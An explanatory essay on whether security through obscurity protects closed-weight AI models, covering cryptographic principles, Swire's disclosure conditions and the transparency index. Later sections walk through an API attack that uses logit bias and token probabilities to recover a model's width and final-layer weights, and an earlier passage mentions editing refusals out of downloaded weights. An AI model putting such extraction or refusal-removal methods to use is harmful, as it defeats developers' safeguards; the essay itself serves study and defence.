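# Security through obscurity in closed-weight AI systems

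## What is security through obscurity, and what does a closed AI system hide?

Security through obscurity is the practice of relying on attackers' ignorance of how a system works as a main protection for it. Security engineers mostly use the phrase as a criticism. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, lists the practice in its public catalogue of common software weaknesses. The entry, *Reliance on Security Through Obscurity*, covers any product with a protection that depends so heavily on obscurity that someone who learns its algorithms or key data can defeat it.

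It is less clear whether the criticism fits the companies that build large AI models. A model consists of its architecture (the plan of the calculation) and its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Many of these companies sell closed-weight models, whose weights they do not publish, whereas anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper. With a closed model, he said, the company controls every interaction with the helper, while with an open one the user takes the helper home. Developers of closed models usually keep other things secret too, from the training data to how their filters work. Some of these secrets serve a protective purpose, but others may protect only the developer's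 market position.

### The argument against secret designs

The classic objection to secret designs comes from military telegraphy. In *La Cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a cipher that an army could use over the telegraph. The second, as translated in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), is that the system should not have to be secret, so that no harm follows if the enemy steals it. The third is that correspondents can remember the key without written notes and change it easily. Kerckhoffs's principle, as cryptographers now use the term, is that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Petitcolas concludes from the two requirements that every secret is a place where a system can break, so a designer should have few secrets and make them easy to replace.

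Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, made the rule a working assumption in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He treated a cipher as a family of transformations, one for each key, so that key $i$ turns a message $M$ into a cryptogram $E = T_i M$. He assumed that the enemy knows the whole family and how likely each key is, but not which key is in use. He expected readers to object that real codebreakers often do not know which system they face, and he gave two answers.

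The first was that the theory already covers this kind of ignorance. If the codebreaker cannot tell which of three known types of cipher the sender chose, the choice of type is one more part of the key. Shannon's formula gives an idea of how little security this adds. The codebreaker needs roughly $H(K)/D$ letters of intercepted text to find a unique solution, where $H(K)$ is the logarithm of the number of equally likely keys and $D$ is the redundancy of the language, about 0.7 decimal digits per letter for English. For a simple substitution cipher, Shannon put the result at about 30 letters. If all three types have equally many keys, hiding which one is in use triples the number of possibilities. That adds $\log_{10} 3 \approx 0.48$ to $H(K)$, so the codebreaker needs only 0.48/0.7 more letters, which is less than one.

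Shannon's second answer dealt with a design so new that the enemy cannot list it as a candidate. He conceded that the enemy starts out ignorant, but thought a designer must expect the enemy to learn the design eventually. He called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe", and realistic in the long run. His formula measures information but not labour, which he treated separately. He noted that two ciphers with equally large keys can differ greatly in the work it takes to break them. If a secret design helps, then, it does so by making the attack take more time and effort.

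Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology carried the rule over from ciphers to computers in 1975. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* proposed eight design principles. Under one of them, open design, a protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easy to guard, and never on the ignorance of potential attackers. Saltzer and Schroeder gave three reasons: many reviewers can examine an open mechanism without weakening it, sceptical users can check that the system is good enough for their purpose, and nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret. Security courses went on using the principles for decades. Levchenko (2017), for example, taught from a scan of the original page in *CSE 127*, a course at the University of California, San Diego.

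That last reason applies only partly to a closed AI model. In 1975, many customers had copies of any widely used system. A hosted model can have millions of users while its weights stay on servers run by the developer and its partners, so popularity alone does not expose the weights. The arguments about review and the sceptical user still apply in full.

Saltzer and Schroeder also noted in a footnote that people who worked in military security generally accepted that a mechanism must not depend on attackers' ignorance. Some would still keep the design secret, because secrecy might make breaking in harder and, especially, increase the risk of detection. MITRE takes nearly the same position today. It says obscurity can be one small part of a layered defence, since it makes more work for an attacker, but is a significant risk as the primary protection. Both camps want a system that stays secure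 even if its design leaks, but they disagree about whether to publish the design. The legal scholar Peter Swire later listed conditions under which hiding it helps.

### Keys, designs and access control

People often use the word "secrecy" for three kinds of protection, all of which can be found at the front door of a block of flats. The first is a secret key. The lock's design is public, since any locksmith can buy the same model and take it apart, but the cut of the key is secret, and a tenant who loses the key can have a new cylinder fitted the same day. The second is access control, such as a porter with a list of residents. The list could be public, as long as the porter can identify each person who arrives. The third is security through obscurity, such as a spare key hidden under a flowerpot. It works only until somebody looks there, and a burglar who learns that people hide keys this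 way will check every flowerpot in the street.

In a computer system, the secret key is a password or a cryptographic key, the design is the program and its rules, and access control is the check on who may do what. Saltzer and Schroeder defined an access control list as a list of the parties authorized to use an object. They also wanted the system to check every access to every object, which requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. None of this requires a hidden design, so a service can publish all of its source code and still refuse unauthorized users.

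However, a secret that is called a key can have the weaknesses of a secret design. One of MITRE's examples of obscurity is a cryptographic key written into the program itself. Everyone who has a copy of the program also has the key, and the maker cannot change it without replacing every copy.

Although the weights of an AI model fit none of these roles neatly, in Shannon's scheme they are closest to the message, which the other measures protect. Keeping them secret no more violates Kerckhoffs's principle than keeping a letter private does. The credentials that unlock the storage are the keys, and the rules on which employees may use those credentials are access control. But the weights resemble a secret design in that the developer cannot usefully change them after a theft, because the thief's copy still works.

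A developer's misuse filter meets MITRE's definition of security through obscurity if it would stop working once people knew how it worked.

### How a hosted model answers a request

Most of what a developer can hide is involved in handling a single request. When someone types a question into a chat application, the application sends the text to the developer's servers through an API (application programming interface), which lets outsiders send requests to a hosted model and receive its answers. The developer usually adds its own text, the system prompt, before the question, with instructions on matters such as tone, forbidden topics and the tools the model may use. An input classifier, typically a smaller model that the developer has trained to recognise dangerous requests, may then screen the text.

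Software next cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each a number. The model combines these numbers with its weights, layer after layer, in the order that the architecture fixes. At the end it has a raw score for every token in its vocabulary that could come next. These scores are the logits. A standard formula converts them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

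Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. For a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The server picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one, thousands of times for a long answer.

Many recent models produce reasoning text before the answer, and the developer decides whether the user sees all of it, a summary or nothing. An output classifier may check the answer as the model generates it and cut it off. The developer can also monitor an account over weeks and ban it. The safeguards, or measures that limit misuse, are the classifiers, the monitoring, the bans and refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests.

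Refusal training is in the weights, while the classifiers and account checks are in the surrounding software, on machines the developer controls. Someone who runs a copy of the weights at home isn't subject to the classifiers or bans, and can also edit the refusals out of the model, a procedure practitioners call abliteration. Cappos told CBS News that the safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless" for this reason. That is strong wording, since removing the refusals takes at least some skill or a download from somebody who has it, but he describes the mechanism correctly.

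A company that hosts its model can cut off a user's access because it controls the system the model runs on. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found users whose requests could support biological weapons development, it banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. CBS News attributes this partly to Claude running on a closed system. Very little of this protection depends on users' ignorance, because the company can ban users even if they know it monitors accounts.

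Researchers call the ability to read a model's weights and observe its internal computations white-box access. Nearly every customer of a closed model has black-box access, which means they can see only the model's inputs and outputs.

### What developers keep back, and from whom

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, is the closest thing to an inventory of what AI companies could disclose. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, including a detailed description of the architecture, the sources and size of the training data, the default system prompt, the reasoning text (called "intermediate tokens" in the index) and the measures against model theft. The table lists the main items a developer may hide and the most likely reasons. One reason is the risk of distillation, which is the training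 of one model on the outputs of another.

| What the developer hides | Mainly from whom | Likely reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and size | Rival developers | Competition. Without the weights, the plan gives a would-be misuser little |
| Weights | Thieves, rivals, and anyone who would remove the safeguards | Misuse, theft and competition at once |
| Training data and methods | Rivals; authors and publishers with copyright claims | Competition and legal exposure; misuse, where a method would help others build a dangerous model |
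| System prompt | Users and rivals | Misuse, since a reader of the instructions can word requests around them; competition, since a rival can copy them |
| Reasoning text | Users and rivals | Competition, because of distillation; misuse, where the working contains details that the answer leaves out |
| Safeguard design | People who want to get past the safeguards | Misuse |
| Existence of unreleased models | Rivals, thieves and the public | Competition over timing; theft, since a thief cannot aim at a model he has not heard of |

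Developers do not advertise copyright as a reason for secrecy, but Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. A company in that position has grounds to say little about its data, whatever it thinks about security.

Developers have both commercial and security reasons to keep weights secret, so the reasons they give are weak evidence of whether the secrecy protects the public. A company that cites safety may be protecting its profits, though the secrecy may still protect the public. It is more useful to judge each item by what an attacker could do with it that he cannot do already. Knowing the exact point at which a classifier blocks a request would plainly help him, but knowing the carbon emissions of a training run would not. According to Wan and colleagues, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and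 emissions in 2024 but no longer did so in 2025. It is hard to think of a security reason for withdrawing the emissions figure.

In the dispute over open weights, too, companies' arguments tend to match their commercial interests. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, arguing in part that openness lets people find and fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote a few days later that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop, CBS News reported. Nvidia's position fits its business of selling chips to anyone who runs a model, and Anthropic's fits its business of selling access to closed models. But Google also sells access to closed models and signed the letter, so commercial interest does not predict every company's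 position. It also does not show which side is right.

Developers seem to have been disclosing less. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's creators, said that companies in the field were becoming less transparent. The average score then rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and fell to about 40 in 2025. The 2024 and 2025 averages are not directly comparable, because the researchers rewrote many of the indicators for 2025 and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Still, Wan and colleagues found that most of the companies scored in both years received lower scores in 2025. The six declines they list range from 2 points at Amazon to 37 at the French developer Mistral, with OpenAI falling 14 and Meta 29. Cases where a company stopped publishing a particular fact, as AI21 Labs did, are stronger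 evidence than the averages.

A company also gets credit on the index for disclosing its measures against theft of the weights. This reflects Kerckhoffs's principle that a sound defence should still work after it has been described. A single point on an index cannot capture how much detail a company can safely give.

### How closed is closed?

"Closed" covers several quite different arrangements. Roughly from the most accessible to the least, they are:

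- A public chat product. Anyone with an account can send text and read the reply, under the developer's own system prompt.
- An API for programmers. Customers write their own system prompts, send requests by the thousand and adjust how the server picks tokens. Some APIs also return the probabilities of the likeliest tokens.
- A fine-tuning service. The customer supplies examples, and the developer trains an adjusted copy of the model on them and hosts it without handing over the weights.
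- A model, or a version with looser safeguards, that the developer offers only to vetted users.
- A model that only the developer's own staff can use.

Customers do not receive the weights in any of the five cases, but the cases differ in how many people can query the model and how much its replies reveal about its inner workings. A programmer with an API account can run experiments that would be tedious in a chat window. Vetting reduces the number of potential attackers, though it may also give those who pass access to a more capable or less restricted model.

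A developer can offer one model at several of these points at once, and not always in the same form. Quantization sets the numerical precision at which a model's weights run, and Wan and colleagues check whether companies disclose it for each main distribution channel. A developer can lower the precision to save money, so two customers who pay for a model of the same name may be using slightly different versions. Some companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, offer both open-weight and closed models.

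A developer that publishes its weights doesn't have to publish anything else. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers in the 2025 index, averaged 30 points, below the overall mean, while IBM and AI21 Labs, also open, averaged 81. Writer, an enterprise developer that Wan and colleagues do not count as open, finished in the top group, so a company can evidently withhold its weights and still disclose a great deal about how it made the model.

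## When does hiding something protect it?

Programmers like to say that there is no security through obscurity, but a well-known slogan of the Second World War was "loose lips sink ships." In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, a draft he circulated in 2001, Swire tried to work out when each slogan is right. He had just spent two years as a privacy adviser in the Clinton White House, where he also worked on encryption and government computer security.

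### Swire's conditions

Swire's usual example is a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. The first trespasser may well fall in. But one who jumps clear will step around the pit on the way out and can tell his friends where it is, after which it catches nobody. Swire draws three factors from this: whether the attacker has attacked before, how much he can learn from an attack, and how easily he can pass on what he learned. He summarizes all three as how closely each attack resembles a first attack.

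The example also depends on how well the trap works on the first trespasser and whether the owner can move it. These two and the previous three make up Swire's five conditions.

How often attackers strike depends mostly on what they lose with each attempt. An army that storms a walled city loses soldiers and money, so it storms few cities. A hacker can send thousands of probes at a firewall and lose almost nothing. Swire reports that the US military's computers came under attack more than 10,000 times a month, and a defensive trick that works the first ten times will not keep working against that many attacks.

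Whether attackers learn about a hidden defence depends on whether they notice it working. When one attacker falls into a pit, the next hears the crash, but an intruder can pass a hidden camera many times without finding out that it exists. Swire therefore thought the case for openness was much weaker for surveillance than for firewalls or packaged software. A hosted AI model has both kinds of defence. When a classifier blocks a request, the user sees the refusal at once and can reword the question. With account monitoring, the user may notice nothing until the company bans him, and even then he may not know which request led to the ban.

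Swire used his sons' video games to show how quickly discoveries can spread. Websites published a new game's secrets almost as soon as it came out. Yet the network security experts he interviewed thought that knowledge of real attacks often spread surprisingly slowly. Many attackers were "script kiddies", who follow someone else's instructions and get stuck if a step fails. A vendor could often gain by keeping quiet about a flaw until it had a repair ready. Later evidence supports this. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, an empirical study, compared flaws that became public through full disclosure with flaws that went through a more limited process. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack. This is a good argument for delaying disclosure, but it doesn't show that anyone can hide a flaw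 permanently.

A defender can make attackers' knowledge worthless by changing the defence. If the pits move at random every night, a map from the day before doesn't help. Swire explains the strength of cryptographic keys in the same way: an eavesdropper who finds Bob's key has learned nothing about Alice's, so he must start again with each user even though everybody uses the same published algorithm. But changing a defence takes work, since somebody must dig the new pits, and new software may bring new bugs.

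Secrecy can also remain useful after the first attack. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) modelled a game in which a defender chooses in each period between truthful disclosure, secrecy and deception. The attacker updates his beliefs after seeing the defender's signal and again after any fight. Even though the attacker learns, secrecy and deception could give the defender more security for the money, possibly over several periods.

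### How fast a hidden defence wears out

A simple calculation shows how these conditions interact. Suppose each attempt has a probability $p$ of exposing a hidden defence, independently of the others. The chance that attackers have exposed it after $n$ attempts is

$$P(n) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 0.1%, a single attempt is nearly hopeless. After 1,000 attempts the chance is 63%, and after 10,000 it is over 99.99%.

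Now suppose the defender replaces the defence every 500 attempts with one that has nothing in common with the old one, and the attackers share everything they find.

| Over 10,000 attempts | No replacement | Replacement every 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that attackers expose at least one defence | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| Highest chance that attackers know the defence now in use | over 99.99% | 39% |
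| Average share of attempts against a defence they already know | 90% | 21% |

Replacing a defence soon makes attackers' discoveries out of date, but it does not prevent exposure. The defender uses 20 defences, and the attackers expose about eight of them on average. The benefit depends heavily on how different the new defence is from the old one. If a developer retrains a classifier on nearly the same examples, an old trick may well get past the new version too.

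Hiding a defence protects it less when attackers share what they find. If 1,000 attackers make ten attempts each, and each attacker has about a 1% chance of finding the defence over those ten attempts, roughly ten will find it. If those ten keep quiet, the defence stays hidden from the other 990, but a single public post from one of them would reveal it to everyone.

In practice nobody knows $p$. Adam Shostack, a security specialist, raised this problem in *Swire on Disclosure*, a review of a later version of the model on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He liked the paper but thought that Swire underrated how hard it is to estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt. Swire agreed in a comment that the estimate is often hard. A defender who guesses too low makes bad decisions. In the example above, if the true figure is 1% instead of 0.1%, attackers have a 99% chance of exposing each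 defence within its 500 attempts. About 80% of attempts are then against a defence that attackers already know, so the replacement schedule is nearly useless.

### Are digital secrets different in kind?

In August 2004 Swire posted the later version to Full Disclosure, a mailing list for security researchers, where it drew harsh criticism. Dave Aitel of the security company Immunity called it "academic fluff". In *Re: New paper on Security and Obscurity* (Aitel, 2004), he argued that analogies between the physical world and information do not work at all, and that the two differ in ways Swire had missed.

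Swire described software with traps on eleven of the twelve routes into its code. He wrote that a hacker with only one copy, which he needs to keep working, would find it too risky to experiment. Aitel's reply the next day, *Re: Security & Obscurity*, mainly criticised this example. Swire was mistaken because a researcher who has the program on his own machine controls it completely. When a trap goes off, he resets the program to its starting state and tries again, so one copy is enough for any number of attempts. Aitel also complained that Swire used the word "attack" for both analysing a program for weaknesses and breaking into a computer on a network.

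This second complaint is more serious than Aitel suggested. An attacker can practice many times in private before attacking the real target. The defender sees only a first attack, but by then the attacker has already learned the secret. Applying Swire's model therefore requires counting the practice attacks, which the defender usually can't see.

*RE: Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (Swire, 2004) replies that computer security often differs from physical security because attackers make many attacks, learn from each one, and talk to each other. Some physical situations have the same features. Swire later added that an attacker may not have continuous access to software that runs on somebody else's system. Aitel partly conceded this, describing web applications as one of the very few cases in which people study a program they do not host.

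A closed AI model falls within that exception. Each probe goes to the developer's servers and leaves a record that the attacker cannot erase, even though he can return the model to its starting state by opening a new conversation. If he gets the weights, however, he can rehearse in private without limit, as Aitel described.

Aitel also asked whether Swire would know if somebody had hacked him that day, and whether he would know if somebody had stolen his chair. The two cases do differ in kind, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. A defender who doesn't know he has lost a secret doesn't know to change it. This makes one of Swire's conditions harder to meet, but the condition still matters. Aitel was right about the software example, and right that Swire had offered little that anyone could test. But he did not show that the number of attacks, or what attackers learn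 from them, matters any less for computers than for pits.

Barry Fitzgerald, another member of the list, made a milder criticism that applies better to hosted models. In his message, which Swire's reply reproduces, he wrote that free-software advocates demand disclosure only of programs that people actually receive. Under the GNU General Public License, the best-known free-software licence, someone who modifies a program but never distributes it does not have to release the code. By that standard, a company that runs a model on its own servers has no obligation to disclose it. But Fitzgerald also believed that anyone who physically holds a locked box can eventually extract its secrets.

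### What openness does for the defender

Secrecy can hinder defenders as well as attackers. Swire gave both effects equal weight in his finished 2004 article, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*. According to the Cybersecurity Wiki's summary of the same title, he sorted cases by how much disclosure helps each side.

| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
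|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |

An army can benefit from hiding a weakness because it knows who its own people are and can order them to fix it without telling the enemy. Disclosure does more good when many third parties run the system and nobody can inform only the friendly ones. For example, the maker of an email program with millions of users cannot tell them all about a fix without hackers finding out.

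In this respect the developer of a hosted model is closer to the army. It can repair the model on its own servers overnight, without customers having to install anything. But other developers whose models have the same weakness learn nothing from a silent repair. Warning them would help them, but it would also help an attacker who saw the warning, which puts the developer in the information-sharing corner.

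Much of the disagreement about whether secrecy protects a system is about what attackers already know. If they find every flaw quickly, disclosure tells them nothing new. Swire compared the belief that they do to the theory that share prices already reflect all available information. He doubted the belief because people who write software had told him that finding new flaws takes skill and hard work. Aitel answered that most people who do this work earn between a petrol-station attendant's pay and a new lawyer's, so it is about as hard as those jobs. Shostack thought the quality of the underground market in such knowledge was difficult to judge. *Gaming Security by Obscurity*, a theoretical paper, questions an older assumption behind the dispute. Modern cryptography assumes limits on attackers' computing power but not on their ingenuity. If ingenuity is scarce too, a secret design can force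 an attacker to do real work.

A company may also hide more than security requires. The Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* summarises a 2006 article in which Swire treated the security and competitive motives as largely independent. He had already argued in his 2001 draft that companies with monopoly power are likely to keep more secret than is good for society.

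### Anderson's equivalence argument

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at the University of Cambridge, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that under ideal conditions openness helps attackers and defenders equally. His argument starts from the way large programs become more reliable with testing. They contain many bugs, some of which turn up within minutes and others only after years. Testers remove the easy ones first, so progress slows. After testing for a time $t$, the rate at which further bugs appear is roughly

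$$r = \frac{K}{t}$$

where $K$ is a constant that depends on the program.

Suppose that hiding the design makes every bug $\lambda$ times harder to find, for testers and attackers alike. The testers' time is then worth only $t/\lambda$, and they leave behind bugs that would turn up at a rate of $\lambda K/t$ for someone who could see the design. But the attackers can't see it either, and they work $\lambda$ times more slowly:

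$$r_{\text{closed}} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{K}{t/\lambda} = \frac{K}{t}$$

The $\lambda$ cancels. With $K = 1$ and 10,000 hours of testing, an attacker can expect to find a bug about once in 10,000 hours. If secrecy makes bugs ten times harder for both testers and attackers to find, the same testing is only as effective as 1,000 hours without secrecy. More bugs remain, so the attacker still needs about 10,000 hours to find one.

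Anderson presented this as a baseline, which helps show what favors secrecy or openness in a real case. The most obvious asymmetry is that a company's own testers can see the hidden design. Secrecy then slows only the attackers, and their rate falls to $K/(\lambda t)$. But openness may bring in outside testers. If they multiply the total testing time by $m$, and the company fixes what they report, the attackers' rate in the open system is $K/(mt)$. On these assumptions, secrecy protects better when $\lambda > m$, that is, when it slows attackers by a larger factor than openness increases testing.

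Slow repairs also upset the balance. An attacker can still find a bug that testers have reported but the company has not fixed, so $t$ should count only the testing that leads to repairs. It is uncertain whether the $K/t$ rule holds at all for AI models. Correcting a faulty line of code usually removes the bug, but training a model to refuse one wording of a dangerous request may leave many other wordings that still work.

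### Why a hidden design can still be a bad bet

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), of New York University, apply lessons from computer security to AI in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity" And What They Mean for Transparent AI*. They grant that hiding a design can help. If a developer builds in the best protections available and keeps their design secret, an attacker must first find out how they work. In the case of the German Enigma cipher machine, for example, Swire notes that Allied mathematicians could make progress on its daily keys only after spies had learned enough about how the machine worked. The secret design delayed the Allies but didn't stop them from breaking the cipher.

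Hall and colleagues object to relying on obscurity for two reasons. First, it is risky and can create a false sense of security, because the flaw exists whether or not anyone has published an attack on it. Second, secrecy tends to make designs worse over time, since fewer people test them and other designers can't learn from the mistakes. The second effect, $m$ in the comparison above, isn't automatic. Hall and colleagues cite security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and the developers fix bugs promptly.

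Hall and colleagues don't ask developers to publish everything. They treat graded disclosure as part of transparency. For example, security researchers commonly report a flaw privately and publish it after allowing time for a fix.

Publishing an AI model's weights may help reviewers less, relative to attackers, than publishing source code does. A reviewer can read source code and follow what each line does. Hall and colleagues point out that many deep-learning systems are hard to inspect this way, so people judge them by their inputs and outputs. A reviewer who has the weights can run valuable experiments on them, but cannot find a mistake simply by reading them. An attacker who has them can remove the model's refusals without understanding much of the rest. A description of the safeguards and how the developer tested them is closer to the kind of openness that Kerckhoffs and his successors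 had in mind.

### Are the weights a key or a design?

A 1999 essay on Slashdot, a technology news site, argued that strong security still relies on obscurity but confines it to particular data, such as a private key. Its version of Kerckhoffs's rule was to "carry all obscurity in the key". One could apply this to AI by treating the architecture as the design and the weights as the key. By that analogy, a developer who publishes the architecture and hides the weights would be following good cryptographic practice.

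A model's weights are like a cryptographic key up to a point. Both are compact secrets. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, although training the model may have taken months and a great deal of hardware. The weights are also all a thief needs once he knows the rest of the system. With the weights, the architecture and enough computing power, he can run the model as well as its owner can.

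A stolen key becomes useless once the owner changes the lock, but stolen weights keep their value to the thief even if the developer trains a replacement at great expense. Time helps the developer more than replacement does, since a stolen model loses much of its commercial value when better ones come out. But a model that can help someone build a weapon may stay dangerous for much longer.

The owner of a random key can also calculate exactly how likely an adversary is to guess it, as the computer scientist Ed Felten pointed out in a 2008 comment on an essay from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University. For a 128-bit key, the chance is one in $2^{128}$, or about one in $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, on each try. No developer can calculate such a figure for a model's weights. Nobody will guess a trillion numbers, but a rival needs only a model that behaves in much the same way.

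An attacker who guesses a key wrong learns only that this one key is wrong, and cryptographers design ciphers so that an attacker can learn nothing useful about the key even from many messages. But every answer from a model is calculated using its weights and so carries a little information about them. The developer also cannot give each customer an unrelated set of weights, as a cryptographer gives each user a separate key, so whatever one customer learns about the model is true of the model that all the others use.

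The weights are therefore more like valuables than a key. Swire's conditions favour the defender much more against theft of the file than against queries to the model. A thief must get past access controls that the developer can change after each attempt, and may come away with nothing if he fails. Queries cost little, customers send them in enormous numbers, and the developer has to answer most of them to stay in business.

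## What can an outsider learn about a hidden model through its API?

In early 2024, two groups of researchers independently found a way to measure part of a closed commercial model exactly, using only the answers it gave to paying customers. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) came from a group mostly at Google DeepMind, and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) came from the University of Southern California. OpenAI had refused to say how large GPT-4 was, citing competition and safety. Both groups wanted to know how well an API hides that kind of information.

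### Why the outputs reveal a model's width

The last step in a language model turns a short list of numbers into a long one. All the earlier steps reduce the text so far to a list $h$ of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the model's width, often a few thousand. The final layer is a table of weights $W$, with one row for each token in the vocabulary and $d$ columns. Multiplying the two gives the logits:

$$z = Wh$$

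A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096 produces 100,000 logits, but they can vary in only 4,096 independent ways.

A toy model with five tokens and $d = 2$ shows how an outsider can find the width. Suppose its final layer is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Prompt | Hidden list $h$ | Logits the outsider sees |
|---|---|---|
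| A | (2, 1) | 2, 1, 3, 3, 1 |
| B | (1, 3) | 1, 3, 4, −1, 8 |
| C | (4, 7) | 4, 7, 11, 1, 17 |

The logits for C are those for A plus twice those for B. The logits for any further prompt will also be a weighted sum of those for A and B. Five unrelated numbers could vary in five independent ways, but these vary in only two, so the outsider concludes that $d = 2$ without seeing $W$ or $h$.

The outsider cannot work out $W$ itself, however. If the developer doubled every number in $W$ and halved every number in $h$, the logits would stay the same. More generally, for any invertible $d \times d$ matrix $G$,

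$$Wh = (WG)(G^{-1}h)$$

so the outputs at best reveal $W$ with its columns mixed together in an unknown way.

Real APIs return probabilities instead of logits, but this hides very little. The formula that converts logits into probabilities implies that

$$\log p_i - \log p_j = z_i - z_j$$

so the probabilities give every difference between two logits. Rounding is more of a nuisance, because no list of outputs is ever an exact mixture of the others. The researchers therefore looked for the point where a new list added nothing but rounding noise. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the number of independent lists grew with every query up to about 2,048 and then stopped. Carlini and colleagues tried the method on six open models and came within one of the published width for five of them. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768, apparently because the model really uses only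 757 of its dimensions.

They knew of no commercial API that returned all the logits. OpenAI's API returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also offered logit bias, a setting that let customers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens, for example to keep a chatbot from using a particular word. By combining these features, a customer could bring any token into the top five and calculate its original logit.

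### What the two groups measured

Carlini's group estimated the widths of five OpenAI models with the company's permission. OpenAI confirmed that all five estimates were exactly right, but asked the researchers not to publish the widths of the two newest models.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
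| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers extracted the final layer of only two models, ada and babbage, for $16 in total. Apart from an unknown mixing of columns, the extracted weights were nearly identical to the real ones. The researchers then deleted the data.

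Finlayson's group collected nearly 6,000 lists of probabilities from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024 and estimated that such a measurement would cost under $1,000. The number of independent lists levelled off between 4,600 and 4,650. The group guessed that the model's true width was 4,096, because designers usually choose a power of two and errors in the data can only make the width look larger. About 500 corrupted lists would explain the difference. The guess is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than what Carlini's group had, because the estimate relies on a convention to correct the measurement and nobody has publicly confirmed it.

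The width also gives a rough idea of a model's total size. Most known models with a width of 4,096 have around 7 billion weights, so Finlayson and colleagues thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably used a similar number for each token. The total could be much higher if the model is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of its weights for each token.

### What stayed hidden

Neither group recovered any other layer, and the final layer cannot be used to answer questions without the others. If gpt-3.5-turbo has a width of 4,096, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 7 billion weights, its final layer contains about 410 million of those weights, or 6%.

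The method doesn't extend to the other layers because their calculations are not linear. Their outputs are not simple mixtures of one another, so counting independent outputs doesn't reveal their weights. Carlini's group saw no obvious way to go beyond the last layer. Earlier researchers had copied entire networks through queries, but only small ones of a much simpler kind. Someone who wants a working copy of a large model must therefore steal its weights or train an imitation on its answers.

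Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that learning the final layer seemed to have no immediate practical consequences. Rivals could mainly learn something about a model's size. The result matters more as evidence about hidden designs in general. Two ordinary API features that were each harmless enough alone exposed weights that OpenAI thought were private, and two groups discovered this at about the same time. Carlini's group took the timing as a sign that malicious actors would probably have found the attack too.

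### How providers changed their APIs, and what it cost

Carlini's group informed the affected companies before publishing, and both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive. The paper discusses several possible defences, most of which take something away from customers:

- Removing logit bias stops these attacks, but developers use it to block unwanted words and to force answers into a fixed format. A simple list of forbidden tokens would preserve part of this.
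- Refusing requests that combine logit bias with probabilities makes the attack about ten times as expensive.
- Adding noise to the logits hides the width but can make the model less useful.
- A different final layer, without the narrow step from $d$ numbers to the whole vocabulary, removes the cause but requires a change to the model itself.

The developer could also fake the width by adding extra columns to the final layer and feeding them random noise too weak to affect the answers but strong enough to look real. In a demonstration, this made GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, appear to have 1,024. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz modelled this sort of deception. It depends on obscurity, because someone who knows about the trick won't trust the measurement.

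Withholding probabilities while keeping logit bias is only a partial fix, because a customer can still find a token's score by adjusting its bias until it becomes the model's first choice. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo with perfectly repeatable answers, Finlayson's group estimated that mapping the outputs would cost about $500 with probabilities and $16,000 without. The higher cost would deter a hobbyist but probably not a rival company.

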